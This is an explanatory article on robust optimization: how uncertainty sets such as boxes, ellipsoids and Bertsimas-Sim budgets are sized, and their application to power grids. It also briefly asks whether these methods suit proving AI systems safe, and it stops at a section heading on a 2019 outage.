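# The price of robustness: tuning the size of uncertainty sets, and whether the method suits AI verification

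## What an uncertainty set is and what its size costs

Robust optimization is a branch of applied mathematics for making decisions when some of the numbers behind them are uncertain. The modeler writes down a set of values the uncertain numbers might take, then looks for the best decision among those that work for every member of the set. Robust control, an older field, applies the same idea to feedback systems such as amplifiers and autopilots. Engineers and planners now use these methods in energy, finance, supply chains, healthcare and structural design.

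In all of these, somebody has to choose the set, and the choice involves a trade-off. As a rough rule for an investor, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008) say in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* that guarding against a bigger set of market returns lowers both the expected return and the chance of losing money. Since the 1990s, researchers have put a lot of work into finding smaller sets that still protect against the things people worry about.

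### The basic terms

Suppose a building has a 1,000 kW electricity supply and the manager wants to run as many heaters as possible. Each heater draws 10 kW, give or take 1 kW. The best single estimate, 10 kW, is the *nominal value*. A manager who uses only this estimate connects 100 heaters, which is the *nominal solution*. This leaves no slack, so the supply overloads whenever the heaters average more than 10 kW.

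The *uncertainty set* is the collection of possible values against which the decision must hold. The obvious choice here is all combinations of draws between 9 and 11 kW per heater. A *robust solution* satisfies its constraints for every member of the set. Although there are infinitely many combinations, the manager only has to check the worst one, with every heater at 11 kW. Ninety heaters would then draw 990 kW and 91 would draw 1,001, so the robust solution is 90 heaters. The *price of robustness* is the performance given up relative to the nominal solution, which here is ten heaters in a hundred, or 10%.

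Whether 10% is too much depends on whether the heaters' errors are linked. If something can push them all up together, leaving out ten heaters gives real protection. If each heater errs independently, the chance that all 90 draw 11 kW is negligible, and most of the lost capacity guards against a case that will almost never happen. *Conservatism* means protection beyond what the real uncertainty requires, which reduces performance. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) gives the example of power planning, where an overly conservative set can lead utilities to build infrastructure that nobody needs.

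A manager who can accept a very rare overload might prefer a *chance constraint*, which allows violations with at most a stated probability, say one in a million. This is probably closer to what most people want, but it requires a probability distribution, which planners often don't have, and it is usually hard to compute with. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) point out in *Robust Optimization* that even evaluating the probability of violating a single linear constraint is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in general) when the errors are independent and uniform. Bertsimas and colleagues compared solving times for the two approaches on a portfolio of ten risky assets. Eight exact probabilistic problems took about 5.2 hours on a laptop, while 600 problems with uncertainty sets took a little under ten minutes. For two of the three kinds of set they tried, the exact answer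 lowered the chance of a loss by at most two or three percentage points.

### What ignoring the uncertainty does

The nominal mistake looks mild in the heater example because a small error in the data causes only a small overload, but in other problems a small error can do more damage. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) tests the effect of such errors on 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection that programmers use to benchmark solvers. These problems are linear programs, which maximize or minimize a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. The heater problem is a tiny linear program if we ignore that heaters come in whole numbers.

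In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) treated as certain every coefficient in an equality constraint and every simple fraction elsewhere, because those probably reflect the structure of the problem. The other coefficients, such as 8.598819, look like measurements or forecasts that nobody knows beyond three or four digits. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski took each program's nominal solution from a commercial solver, shifted the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%, and checked the constraints again. In 13 of the 90 programs, the nominal solution now violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side (the limit the constraint sets). Ben-Tal and colleagues add that the violation exceeded 100% in six of the 13 and reached 210,000% in the worst, PILOT4.

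One constraint of PILOT4, which the book prints in full, shows how an error of one part in ten thousand can do this. The constraint requires a total of at least 23.4. The nominal solution meets that limit exactly, by adding a single positive term of about 104,958 to seven negative terms that sum to about −104,935. An error of 0.1% in the negative terms comes to about 105, so the worst case misses the limit by 450%. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the constraint fails half the time, and the average violation is 125%. These violations are large because the constraint's large terms nearly cancel. An optimizer doesn't avoid such solutions, since it searches at the edge of what the constraints allow.

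Making the NETLIB solutions robust to errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1% in every program. This is only limited evidence that robustness worsens the objective slightly in general, because 0.1% is a very small uncertainty. In the heater example, the uncertainty is 10% and robustness worsens the objective by 10%.

The price of robustness can also overstate the loss from choosing the robust solution, because it compares that solution with a performance the nominal solution may not deliver. Ben-Tal and colleagues give the example of a drug maker who can extract an active ingredient from two raw materials. One is slightly cheaper per gram of ingredient, but its strength varies by 2%, while the other's varies by only 0.5%. The nominal plan buys only the cheaper material and has a projected profit of $8,820, but the profit falls to $6,929 if the material is weak. The robust plan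 buys only the steadier material and has a guaranteed profit of $8,295. This is 5.95% below the nominal plan's projected profit, and that difference is the price of robustness. But if weak and strong material are equally likely, the nominal plan earns on average about 11% less than projected, which is less than the robust plan's guaranteed profit.

### From the full worst case to ellipsoids

A. L. Soyster published the first method of this kind in 1973. It sets every uncertain coefficient to its worst value and solves the linear program that results. For the heaters this is the plan with 90. Write a constraint as Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b, where the xⱼ are the decisions and each coefficient aⱼ may differ from its nominal value by up to dⱼ. Soyster's approach then adds a margin for every coefficient at once:

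Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ dⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b

This needs no probabilities, and the new problem is about as easy to solve as the old one. But Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call the approach "extremely conservative" in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*. Ben-Tal and colleagues know of only two publications on the subject in the two decades after it was proposed.

Work resumed around 1997, when Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski, and independently Laurent El Ghaoui and his coauthors, developed robust versions of a wide class of convex problems. Their best-known proposal replaces the box of all possible values with an ellipsoid. Measure each coefficient's deviation as a fraction of its maximum dⱼ. The ellipsoidal set then contains every combination in which the squares of these fractions sum to no more than Ω², where Ω is a safety parameter that the designer picks. Any one coefficient may deviate a lot, but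 they can't all do so together. The constraint becomes

Σ aⱼxⱼ + Ω √(Σ dⱼ²xⱼ²) ≤ b

which is no longer linear, though algorithms that matured in the 1990s solve such problems efficiently at large scale. With n identical heaters the margin is Ω√n kW, where Soyster's is n kW. For large n that is a big saving.

The case for this set rests on a theorem. If the deviations are independent, average zero and never exceed their stated maximum, then a solution that satisfies the ellipsoidal constraint violates the real one with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2). The distribution can otherwise have any shape, which makes the theorem much more usable than an exact chance constraint. The bound is below one in a million for Ω = 5.26 and below one in a trillion for Ω = 7.44. The manager can therefore connect 94 heaters at one-in-a-million risk or 92 at one in a trillion, compared with 90 under full protection.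 The 94-heater plan has room for every heater to run about 0.54 kW high at the same time.

The gap between the two kinds of set can be larger than it is for the heaters. In their 2002 paper, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna from 40 rings to keep its response in unwanted directions low. The nominal design had an unwanted response of 0.018 when calculated without errors, but 97 or more in each of 100 simulations with errors of up to 0.1% in the ring settings. The design based on a box set had an unwanted response of 0.110 and the one based on an ellipsoidal set had 0.065, and both kept those levels under the same errors.

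Independence is the most worrying assumption. A simple heating element's power draw rises with the square of the voltage, so a supply running 5% high makes every heater draw about 10% more. The 94 heaters then draw about 1,034 kW and overload the supply. The high voltage is a *common cause*, a single event that makes many quantities deviate together, and the theorem doesn't apply to it for any Ω. The theorem also fails if the nominal value is biased. If the heaters really average 10.7 kW, 94 of them are already too many. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn against using ellipsoids this way without strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and extreme ones are rare.

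Designers can also tune Ω by experiment, which sacrifices less performance, but the risk estimate then rests on the experiment rather than a theorem. In the book's example, a portfolio can include 200 assets, one of them cash that pays 5%. Planning for the full worst case keeps all the money in cash. Combining the box with an ellipsoid at Ω = 3.255 gives a portfolio with a promised profit of 12% and at most a 0.5% chance of earning less. The risk in a simulation was about a tenth of that limit, so Ben-Tal and colleagues lowered Ω to 2.589, which raised the promised profit to 14.7% with a simulated risk of 0.47%. If the simulation is right, the risk is still within the 0.5% limit, but at this Ω the theorem only guarantees a risk below about 3.5%. The simulation used one distribution, in which every return sits at one end of its range or the other with equal probability, whereas the theorem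 covers every distribution that meets its conditions.

### Soundness and coverage

A guarantee from any of these methods can fail for lack of soundness or lack of coverage, which people often confuse. A guarantee has *soundness* if its proof is right, meaning that the property holds for every member of the stated set, or with the stated probability under the stated assumptions. It has *coverage* if the real system lies in the stated set, or obeys the stated probability assumptions. Soundness depends on the mathematics and software. Nothing inside the optimization can check coverage, because it is a claim about the world.

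Suppose the manager wants to run more than 90 heaters and shrinks the set, assuming that each one draws between 9.5 and 10.5 kW. The robust answer rises to 95, and the proof is as good as before, because 95 heaters stay within 1,000 kW for every combination in the new set. But if the heaters can in fact draw 11 kW each, the load may reach 1,045 kW. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only draws within the set. Shrinking an uncertainty set always leaves the proof valid but makes the true values more likely to fall outside the set.

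Soundness can fail even when coverage is good. For problems with no convenient exact form, *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) recommends solving for a few scenarios, then searching the uncertainty set for another scenario that breaks the solution. That scenario is added to the list and the process repeats until no such scenario remains. If the search misses one, the solution is unsafe even if the set describes reality perfectly.

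One basic assumption of robust optimization, according to Ben-Tal and colleagues, is that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when" the actual data lie inside the uncertainty set. They describe a guarantee under which you definitely survive errors of up to 15% but may die at 15.1%. If 15.1% is a worry, they suggest doing what a civil engineer would do and protecting against 30%. The larger set covers those errors but worsens the objective value the solution can guarantee.

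A decision is robust only relative to a particular uncertainty set. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) includes an example in which a solution that is robust for one set does worse than the nominal solution when judged by another. Choosing a set's size by how much performance one is willing to give up carries a related risk. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) describes "inverse robustness", where the designer fixes the most performance they will give up and looks for the largest set that limit allows. This is a sensible way to negotiate a safety margin, but the resulting set reflects the designer's limit, and someone still has to ask whether the plant will stay inside it.

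An ellipsoidal set can give its probability guarantee without containing any outcome that can occur. Suppose each of the 94 heaters always draws either 9 or 11 kW, at random. The squared deviations then sum to 94, while the set at Ω = 5.26 allows only about 28, so every possible outcome lies outside the set. The one-in-a-million bound still holds, because it requires only that the heaters' draws are independent, centred on 10 kW and never more than 1 kW off. Someone auditing the plan should test those three assumptions, and would learn nothing from checking how often the observed draws fall inside the ellipsoid.

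Enlarging the set until nobody can doubt its coverage makes the solution more conservative. If the manager assumes only that a heater draws between 0 and 2,000 kW, the robust number of heaters is zero. This is a *vacuous guarantee*, one that is true but too loose to permit any useful action.

Some researchers hope to prove that AI systems are safe under every model in a set of world models, which are mathematical descriptions of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. A set that reflects our actual uncertainty may have to be so large that the guarantee is vacuous. Can designers shrink the set, as engineers have done in problems involving loads, prices and antennas, and still have good reason to believe that it covers the real world?

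## A cap on how many coefficients go wrong: the Bertsimas-Sim budget

If the heaters' errors are independent, all of the heaters are unlikely to draw 11 kW at once. One way to shrink the set is therefore to limit how many heaters can be at their worst at once. Bertsimas and Sim proposed such a limit for linear programs in *The Price of Robustness* (2001, published in a journal in 2004). They wrote the limit as Γ (gamma), and most later researchers call it the *budget of uncertainty*. It is still one of the most popular ways to make a robust solution less conservative. But Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026), in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, say that a principled way to build such a set from data is still "largely unknown".

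### The set and the margin it requires

Take again a constraint Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b, in which n of the coefficients are uncertain and each may differ from its nominal value by up to dⱼ. Write ηⱼ for the actual deviation as a fraction of dⱼ, so that ηⱼ lies between −1 and 1. The budgeted set contains every combination of coefficients for which

|η₁| + |η₂| + … + |ηₙ| ≤ Γ

With Γ = 0, no coefficient can deviate, so the robust solution is the nominal one. Raising Γ to n lets every coefficient deviate fully, which gives Soyster's plan for the full worst case. An intermediate value such as Γ = 25 lets 25 coefficients reach their worst values, or 50 go halfway. Γ doesn't have to be a whole number. At Γ = 24.3, 24 coefficients can deviate fully and one more can use 0.3 of its range.

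Coefficient j can raise the left side of the constraint by at most dⱼ|xⱼ|. In the worst case, the coefficients for which this number is largest are the ones that deviate, so for a whole number Γ the set requires a margin equal to the sum of the Γ largest values of dⱼ|xⱼ|. Bertsimas and Sim call this the protection function and write it β(x, Γ). *A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing* (Shao, 2026) gives a short proof as part of a study of how a firm can choose prices from a fixed menu and still meet a profit margin if demand is lower than expected. The proof is that a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of the set, where each coefficient either deviates fully or doesn't deviate at all.

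Each heater can add 1 kW, so with Γ = 25 the margin is 25 kW. The total of 10 kW per heater plus this margin must fit within 1,000 kW, so the manager can connect 97 heaters. The price of robustness falls from 10% to 3%.

### Why the problem stays linear

"The sum of the Γ largest terms" isn't a linear expression, because the decision determines which terms are largest. Writing a separate linear constraint for each choice of 25 coefficients out of 100 would take about 2.4 × 10²³ constraints. Bertsimas and Sim avoided this by using linear programming duality. Every linear program that maximizes one quantity has a dual, which is a linear program that minimizes another. Under mild conditions the two have the same optimal value, and any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints gives an upper bound on the original maximum.

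The derivation starts by fixing the decision x and writing the margin as a small linear program, where zⱼ is the fraction of coefficient j's range that the worst case uses:

maximize Σ dⱼ|xⱼ|zⱼ subject to Σ zⱼ ≤ Γ and 0 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 1

Its dual has one variable q for the budget and one variable pⱼ for each coefficient:

minimize Γq + Σ pⱼ subject to q + pⱼ ≥ dⱼ|xⱼ|, with q and every pⱼ at least 0

We can think of q as a threshold and pⱼ as the amount by which a term exceeds it. Suppose the four terms are 5, 4, 2 and 1 and Γ is 2, so the margin should be 5 + 4 = 9. With a threshold of 3, the excesses are 2 and 1, and the dual gives 2 × 3 + 2 + 1 = 9. A threshold of 1 gives 10, which is too much, and no threshold gives less than 9.

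The last step is to put the dual back into the constraint. Any q and pⱼ that satisfy the dual's conditions give a number at least as large as the true margin, so if that number fits under the limit, the true margin fits too. Conversely, if the true margin fits, some choice of q and pⱼ matches it exactly. The word "minimize" can therefore go, and the solver only has to find one choice that works:

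Σ aⱼxⱼ + Γq + Σ pⱼ ≤ b

q + pⱼ ≥ dⱼyⱼ and −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ, with q, pⱼ and yⱼ at least 0

The variable yⱼ replaces |xⱼ|. Γ and dⱼ are fixed numbers, so no variable multiplies another and the new program is linear. It is only moderately larger than the old one. Solving it also gives the rate at which more protection (a higher Γ) worsens the objective. This rate is q times the constraint's shadow price, which is the gain from relaxing the constraint's limit by one unit.

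Linearity is convenient for ordinary linear programs but matters more when decisions must be whole numbers, such as which trucks to send or which items to load. An integer linear program with a budget is still an integer linear program, so the usual software can solve it, whereas an ellipsoidal set would put a square root into every constraint.

The result is stronger for a common class of problems in which each decision is yes or no and only the costs are uncertain. In a companion paper from 2003, Bertsimas and Sim showed that the robust version of such a problem can be solved by solving n + 1 ordinary problems, a result restated in *Robust Permutation Flowshops Under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2026). Once the threshold q is fixed, Γq is a constant and each chosen item costs its nominal amount plus whatever part of its possible increase exceeds q, so the problem is the original one with different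 costs. The best threshold is always zero or one of the n possible increases, so the solver tries each of them and keeps the answer with the lowest total cost. For example, finding a robust route through a network of 1,308 streets takes 1,309 ordinary route searches.

Sets of other shapes can be much harder to handle. Fairbrother and colleagues note that if the set is a list of past scenarios, all non-trivial problems of this yes-or-no kind become NP-hard. Adding a budget also makes many tractable problems outside this class NP-hard, according to *Robust Permutation Flowshops Under Budgeted Uncertainty*.

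### A certain guarantee and a probable one

If the deviations stay within the budget, the robust solution is certain to satisfy its constraint. This holds whatever the probabilities are and however the deviations depend on one another. In the heater example, the supply can't overload as long as no more than 25 heaters draw too much.

The second guarantee covers cases where more than Γ coefficients deviate. Suppose the deviations are independent and symmetric, meaning that each is as likely to be high by some amount as low by the same amount. Then the probability that the solution violates the constraint is at most

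exp(−Γ²/2n)

The proof first turns the question into one about Γ alone. Let S be the set of Γ coefficients with the largest dⱼ|xⱼ|, and let w be the smallest of those values. (We can ignore the signs of the xⱼ because the deviations are symmetric.) A violation requires the total error, Σ ηⱼdⱼ|xⱼ|, to exceed the margin, which is the sum of dⱼ|xⱼ| over S. Moving the errors of the coefficients in S to the other side, the errors outside S must exceed the sum over S of dⱼ|xⱼ|(1 − ηⱼ), which is at least w times the sum of (1 − ηⱼ). Dividing by w and rearranging gives

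Σ γⱼηⱼ > Γ

where the weight γⱼ is 1 for coefficients in S and at most 1 for the rest. So the constraint can fail only if a weighted sum of n independent errors exceeds Γ.

The rest is a standard argument about sums of independent errors. For any positive number θ, Markov's inequality bounds the probability by the average of exp(θ Σ γⱼηⱼ) divided by exp(θΓ). Because the errors are independent, this average is a product of n averages, one for each error. Because the errors are symmetric, the odd powers in each average's series cancel, and each average is at most exp(θ²/2). The probability is therefore at most exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ). Setting θ = Γ/n minimizes this and gives the bound.

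The bound is simple but loose. Bertsimas and Sim also proved a tighter one, by induction on n:

B(n, Γ) = 2⁻ⁿ [(1 − μ) C(n, ⌊ν⌋) + C(n, ⌊ν⌋ + 1) + … + C(n, n)]

Here ν = (n + Γ)/2, ⌊ν⌋ is ν rounded down, μ is the fraction that rounding removes, and C(n, l) is the number of ways to choose l things from n. When n + Γ is even, the bound is the probability of getting at least ν heads in n tosses of a fair coin. In the worst distribution that satisfies the assumptions, a fair coin toss decides which end of its range each coefficient takes, and for this distribution the bound can't be improved.

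The two bounds give the following budgets for a risk below 1% in a single constraint.

| Uncertain coefficients | Γ from exp(−Γ²/2n) | Γ from the binomial bound | Binomial Γ as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

Five coefficients need full protection because five coin tosses all come up heads about 3% of the time. For large n, the binomial bound is close to the tail of a normal distribution, and the required budget is roughly 1 + 2.33√n, so quadrupling the number of coefficients roughly doubles the budget. The square root appears because independent errors partly cancel, so their total typically grows in proportion to √n, while the worst case grows in proportion to n.

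For the 97 heaters, Γ = 25 gives a binomial bound of about 0.7% on the risk. If the allowed risk is one in a million, the exponential bound allows 94 heaters, the same as the ellipsoidal set, and the binomial bound allows 95.

The two kinds of set agree this closely because the heaters are identical. Bertsimas and Sim compared the margins of the two sets when both give the same exponential bound. The budgeted margin can exceed the ellipsoidal one by a factor that grows as the fourth root of n, while the ellipsoidal margin can exceed the budgeted one only by a constant factor. For terms drawn at random between 0 and 1, the two margins grow at the same rate. Bertsimas and Sim called the comparison inconclusive and thought computation on real problems should decide it.

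### What the budget saved in three problems

In their first experiment, Bertsimas and Sim chose from 200 items to load into a cargo hold with a capacity of 4,000. Each item had a nominal weight between 20 and 29 that could be wrong by 10%. Ignoring the errors gave a cargo worth 5,592, and protecting against all of them gave 5,283, which is 5.5% less. A budget of Γ = 36.8 gave 5,506, a loss of 1.5%, with at most a 0.57% chance of overloading. Raising Γ to 70.7 lowered the bound on that chance to below one in two million, with a loss of 2.9%, about half the loss from full protection.

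By contrast, accepting some risk improved the objective only slightly in PILOT4, the linear program whose nominal solution failed so badly under small errors. This time the uncertain coefficients could be off by 2%, and full protection worsened the objective by 7.11%. Allowing a risk bound of 2.3% reduced that loss only to 6.90%, and a bound of 16% reduced it only to 6.51%. No constraint in PILOT4 has more than 29 uncertain coefficients, and 21 of the constraints have only one, so there is little chance for errors to cancel out.

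Bertsimas and Sim concluded that budgets are more attractive when there are more uncertain coefficients. They point out that limiting the risk to one in ten thousand worsens the objective by about 2% in the cargo problem and 7% in PILOT4. This comparison is a little unfair because the problems also differ in the size of their errors and in what they optimize. But the conclusion still holds if we measure each loss as a share of the loss under full protection. With the risk bounded at about 0.04%, that share is 36% for the cargo problem, while for PILOT4 it is 99% even with a bound three times as high.

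These bounds apply to one constraint at a time. PILOT4 has 93 constraints with uncertain coefficients. If each has up to a 1% chance of being violated, the chance that at least one is violated could be as high as 93%. To keep the overall risk below 1%, each constraint would need a bound of about one in ten thousand, which makes the possible savings smaller still.

The remaining experiment used a portfolio of 150 stocks, in which stocks with higher expected returns also had wider ranges. Expected returns ran from 15%, give or take 2.4 percentage points, for the safest stock to 20%, give or take 29 points, for the riskiest. The program maximized the guaranteed return for a given uncertainty budget.

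As Γ rose from 0 to 17, the money gradually spread from the riskiest stock to all 150. From 17 to 41 the portfolio didn't change, because each stock could now lower the return by the same amount, about 0.1 percentage points, and no reshuffling could help. At about 41, all the money moved into the single safest stock, whose promised return was 12.7% whatever the budget. The spread portfolio had an expected return of 16.8%, and each extra unit of Γ lowered its promised return by that 0.1 points, so by Γ = 41 it had also fallen to 12.7%.

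A designer who expects the portfolio to change gradually with Γ could misread this. In 10,000 simulations, the risk of earning less than the promised return fell from 6% at Γ = 20 to 0.07% at Γ = 40, but the portfolio was the same, so the whole improvement came from lowering the promised return. When the portfolio did change, at Γ = 41, the lowest simulated return rose only from 12.5% to 12.7%, while the expected return fell by 1.8 points and the standard deviation nearly doubled. Setting Γ above 41 means assuming that so many stocks will fall together that spreading the money no longer helps. That may be right in a crash, but the probability bound rests on a different assumption.

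### One cold day

The budget of 25 for the heaters assumes that their power draws are independent. Suppose that half of all days are cold, and that every heater draws 11 kW on a cold day and 9 kW on a mild one. Each heater on its own still behaves as the theorem requires, because it averages 10 kW, is never more than 1 kW off, and is as likely to be high as low. But on a cold day the 97 heaters draw 1,067 kW together, so the supply overloads on half of all days, even though the manager calculated a risk below 1%.

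Raising Γ a little doesn't fix this. A plan with 91 heaters would draw 1,001 kW on a cold day, so every plan with more than 90 heaters fails half the time. The certain guarantee still holds, but it covers only days when the deviations add up to 25 or less, and on cold days they add up to 97.

Much smaller shared effects can also use up the margin, especially in large systems. With 2,000 heaters, the 1% budget is 105, which leaves a margin of 105 kW. If every heater drew 0.053 kW (about half a percent) more than expected, the margin would be gone. The square-root law saves the most when n is large, which is also when the guarantee tolerates the least dependence between errors.

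Bertsimas and Sim included a remedy in the same paper. They assume that a few sources of uncertainty affect all the coefficients in a constraint, and write each coefficient as

aⱼ + g₁ⱼη₁ + g₂ⱼη₂ + …

where each η is now a source, such as the weather, and gₖⱼ is the effect of source k on coefficient j. The sources must be independent and symmetric, but the coefficients no longer have to be. The budget caps the number of sources that go wrong. The effect of source k on the whole constraint is |Σ gₖⱼxⱼ|, and the margin is the sum of the Γ largest of these effects. Duality keeps the problem linear as before, and the binomial bound applies with n replaced by the number of sources. Their example is a portfolio whose predicted returns come from a regression, where a few factors move every asset.

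When the weather is the only source, a budget can't reduce the margin, which has to cover the weather fully, so the manager is back to 90 heaters and a price of 10%. Suppose instead that the weather moves all the heaters together by up to 0.5 kW, and each heater also has an independent error of up to 0.5 kW. With 94 heaters there are 95 sources, and a budget of 25 again keeps the bound below 1%. The worst case uses one unit of the budget on the weather, which adds 47 kW, and the other 24 on individual heaters, which add 12 kW. The total is 999 kW, so the manager can connect 94 heaters at a price of 6%. The old plan with 97 would still overload on almost every cold day.

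The remedy depends on knowing the shared sources and how strongly each one acts. A manager who never thought of the weather would calculate 97 heaters again, with the same reassuring bound, and the algebra would be right with or without the weather. Records from mild days alone wouldn't reveal the problem, and real engineering systems have had many common causes that nobody listed in advance.

### Budgets larger than the decision can use

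Even when the errors are independent, a fixed Γ can be too cautious. The usual formula calculates Γ from n, the number of uncertain coefficients in the problem, but a solution may use only a few of them. For example, a route planner might choose 40 roads from thousands with uncertain travel times, and only delays on those 40 would affect the trip.

In one test, Poss (2013), in *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty*, used a road network in Iowa with 2,684 links, each of which could cost up to nine times its nominal amount. At a risk of 1%, the usual formula gives a budget of about 121. The best route contains fewer links than that, so the cap has no effect and the method plans for every link at its highest cost.

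Poss replaces the fixed budget Γ with one that depends on the solution. In the simplest version, the budget is √(−2m ln ε), where ε is the accepted risk and m is the number of uncertain items the solution uses. This is the exponential bound with m in place of n. The same replacement works for the binomial bound, and would give a route of 40 links a budget of about 16. The probability guarantee is unchanged because items the solution leaves out contribute no error.

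In the Iowa test at 1% risk, the guaranteed cost was 408% of the nominal cost with the fixed budget and 310% with the variable budget. At 10% risk, the figures were 407% and 246%. Across Poss's experiments, the variable budget lowered the guaranteed cost by between less than 1% and 40%. The savings were much smaller in a network design problem than on roads. Poss's earlier paper, *Robust combinatorial optimization with variable budgeted uncertainty* (2012), reports that the price of robustness fell by 18% on average for loading problems like the cargo one.

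The improvement takes more computing time. Solving the Iowa problem exactly took several minutes rather than a few seconds. A straight-line approximation to the budget function took about twice as long as the fixed budget and came within one or two percentage points of the exact answer. Since the approximation requires solving only n + 1 ordinary problems, there seems little reason to use a fixed Γ when solutions pick a few items from many.

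A budget can also be so large that raising it further doesn't change the decision. Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2019), in *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization*, study a grid operator who doesn't know how much wind power will be available and pays a penalty for wind that goes unused. A larger Γ means more possible wind. Beyond some point the grid can't absorb any more, because the conventional generators can't go below their minimum output. Raising Γ past that point increases the calculated worst-case cost but leaves the plan the same. The paper therefore first finds the range of wind that the system can use and then applies the budget within that range. Every remaining unit of Γ can then affect the plan, which gives the operator a more useful picture of the trade-off.

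### A test on Chicago traffic

Most of the evidence so far comes from artificial errors that satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but two papers use real traffic data, which is a harder test. Dokka and Goerigk (2017), in *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems*, built six kinds of uncertainty set from one day of speed measurements in Chicago and compared the routes they produced. Chassein, Dokka and Goerigk (2018), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty Sets for Data-Driven Robust Shortest Path Problems*, repeated the comparison with 46 days of data.

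The larger study used a network of 538 junctions and 1,308 street segments, with 271 snapshots of traffic from the morning rush hour. Chassein and colleagues built each uncertainty set from three quarters of the snapshots and kept the rest for testing. They tried 20 sizes of every set on the same 200 random trips, and recorded the average travel time, the worst time and the average of the worst 5%.

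The budgeted set did badly. For most sets, increasing the size made the average trip slower but the worst trips faster, as a robust method should. Increasing Γ tended to make performance worse without making the worst trips faster. Simple intervals, in which every street can be slow at once, gave better routes when Chassein and colleagues scaled them down, and the resulting problem is easier to solve. Both studies advise against budgeted sets for this problem. Ellipsoidal sets were among the best, and their results held up on the snapshots kept for testing. The set made directly from past scenarios did best on the data used to build it but lost its advantage on new data.

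There is little evidence that the result comes from shared causes, such as rain or an accident slowing many streets together. When Chassein and colleagues tried an ellipsoid that ignores all correlations between streets, the travel times changed by less than 0.005%. Part of the reason may be how a budget counts delays. Once a route contains Γ streets with large possible delays, any further street with a smaller possible delay counts only at its average time, so a long route through many moderately unreliable streets can look better than it is. Both studies used a fixed Γ rather than one that depends on the route, so they don't show how Poss's version would have performed.

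The budgeted set's computational advantage over ellipsoids may also matter less than it did. Finding a robust route with an ellipsoid is NP-hard in general, but for the version without correlations, Chassein and colleagues developed an algorithm that beat a standard commercial solver by several orders of magnitude. *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (2025) introduces another kind of set and tests it on the same morning data. After some preparation, finding a robust route with this set takes no longer than an ordinary route search.

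Budgeted sets did better in another test on real data, the ten-asset portfolio that Bertsimas and colleagues used to compare solving times. When the historical returns described the future exactly, the budgeted set was often more conservative than the other two sets. But when they randomly changed every past return by up to 1%, the budgeted set's trade-off between return and risk hardly moved, while the chance of a loss rose by as much as five or six percentage points for the portfolios that had been exactly optimal. With changes of up to 5%, the budgeted results were still about the same, while those of the other methods were severely distorted.

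## Planning for at most k failures: power grids, redundant software and language models

Stock returns and travel times deviate a little all the time, so anyone with enough records can check how they move together. Engineers also set budgets for component failures, which are rare and all-or-nothing. The budget is then a whole number k, and the plan has to work even if any k components fail. It is hard to check whether more than k will fail together, because on most days none fail.

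### The N-1 rule

Generation and demand on a power grid must match from second to second. Great Britain's grid runs at about 50 hertz (cycles per second), and its frequency falls whenever demand exceeds generation. If it falls far enough, the whole system can shut down, so the operator pays the owners of batteries, power stations and other sources to be ready to supply more power within seconds.

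Grid operators commonly set the size of this reserve using some version of the N-1 rule, which requires a system of N components to keep working after losing any one of them. The rule is a budget of uncertainty with Γ = 1, so the reserve has to match the largest single loss. If three stations produce 900, 700 and 500 MW, the operator needs 900 MW of reserve. Planning for any two failures would take 1,600 MW, and for all three, 2,100 MW.

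A budget of one failure makes sense if failures are rare and independent, but weather can make many components fail at once. *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (Bell, 2026), a power engineer's report for the British energy regulator, says that an overhead line's fault rate can be 1,000 or even 10,000 times higher in storms than in normal conditions. Suppose that storms fill 1% of hours and raise every line's fault rate 1,000-fold, and that faults on different lines are otherwise independent. Two given lines then fail in the same hour about 83 times as often as they would if their faults were fully independent, with the same average rates.

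The British security standard allows for some of this. Its list of events includes the loss of both circuits of a double overhead line, which share the same towers. This resembles Bertsimas and Sim's remedy for dependent errors, in which the budget limits the number of sources of error rather than the number of coefficients they affect.

Researchers have also applied Γ to the errors in a grid's forecasts. In the unit commitment problem, the operator must choose a day ahead which power stations to start, without knowing exactly what demand or wind will be. Bertsimas, Litvinov, Sun, Zhao and Zheng (2013) tested a budget on New England's system in *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem*. In each hour, Γ caps the total deviation from forecast across all the points where power enters or leaves the network. The model fixes the on-off schedule in advance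 and lets the stations adjust their output once the real demand is known. In simulations, this plan cost less on average than the usual method of adding a fixed reserve, and its costs varied much less.

That model is slightly too optimistic, because it lets the stations adjust as if the operator knew the whole day's demand in advance. *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem* (Lorca, Sun and colleagues, 2015) makes each hour's decision depend only on what the operator knows by then. On a standard test network and a real system with 2,736 connection points, this model significantly outperformed the earlier kind on both cost and reliability.

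A budget suits forecast errors well because the operator sees a new set of them every hour from across the whole network, including any correlations the weather produces. Failures of large power stations provide far less data.

### The outage of 9 August 2019

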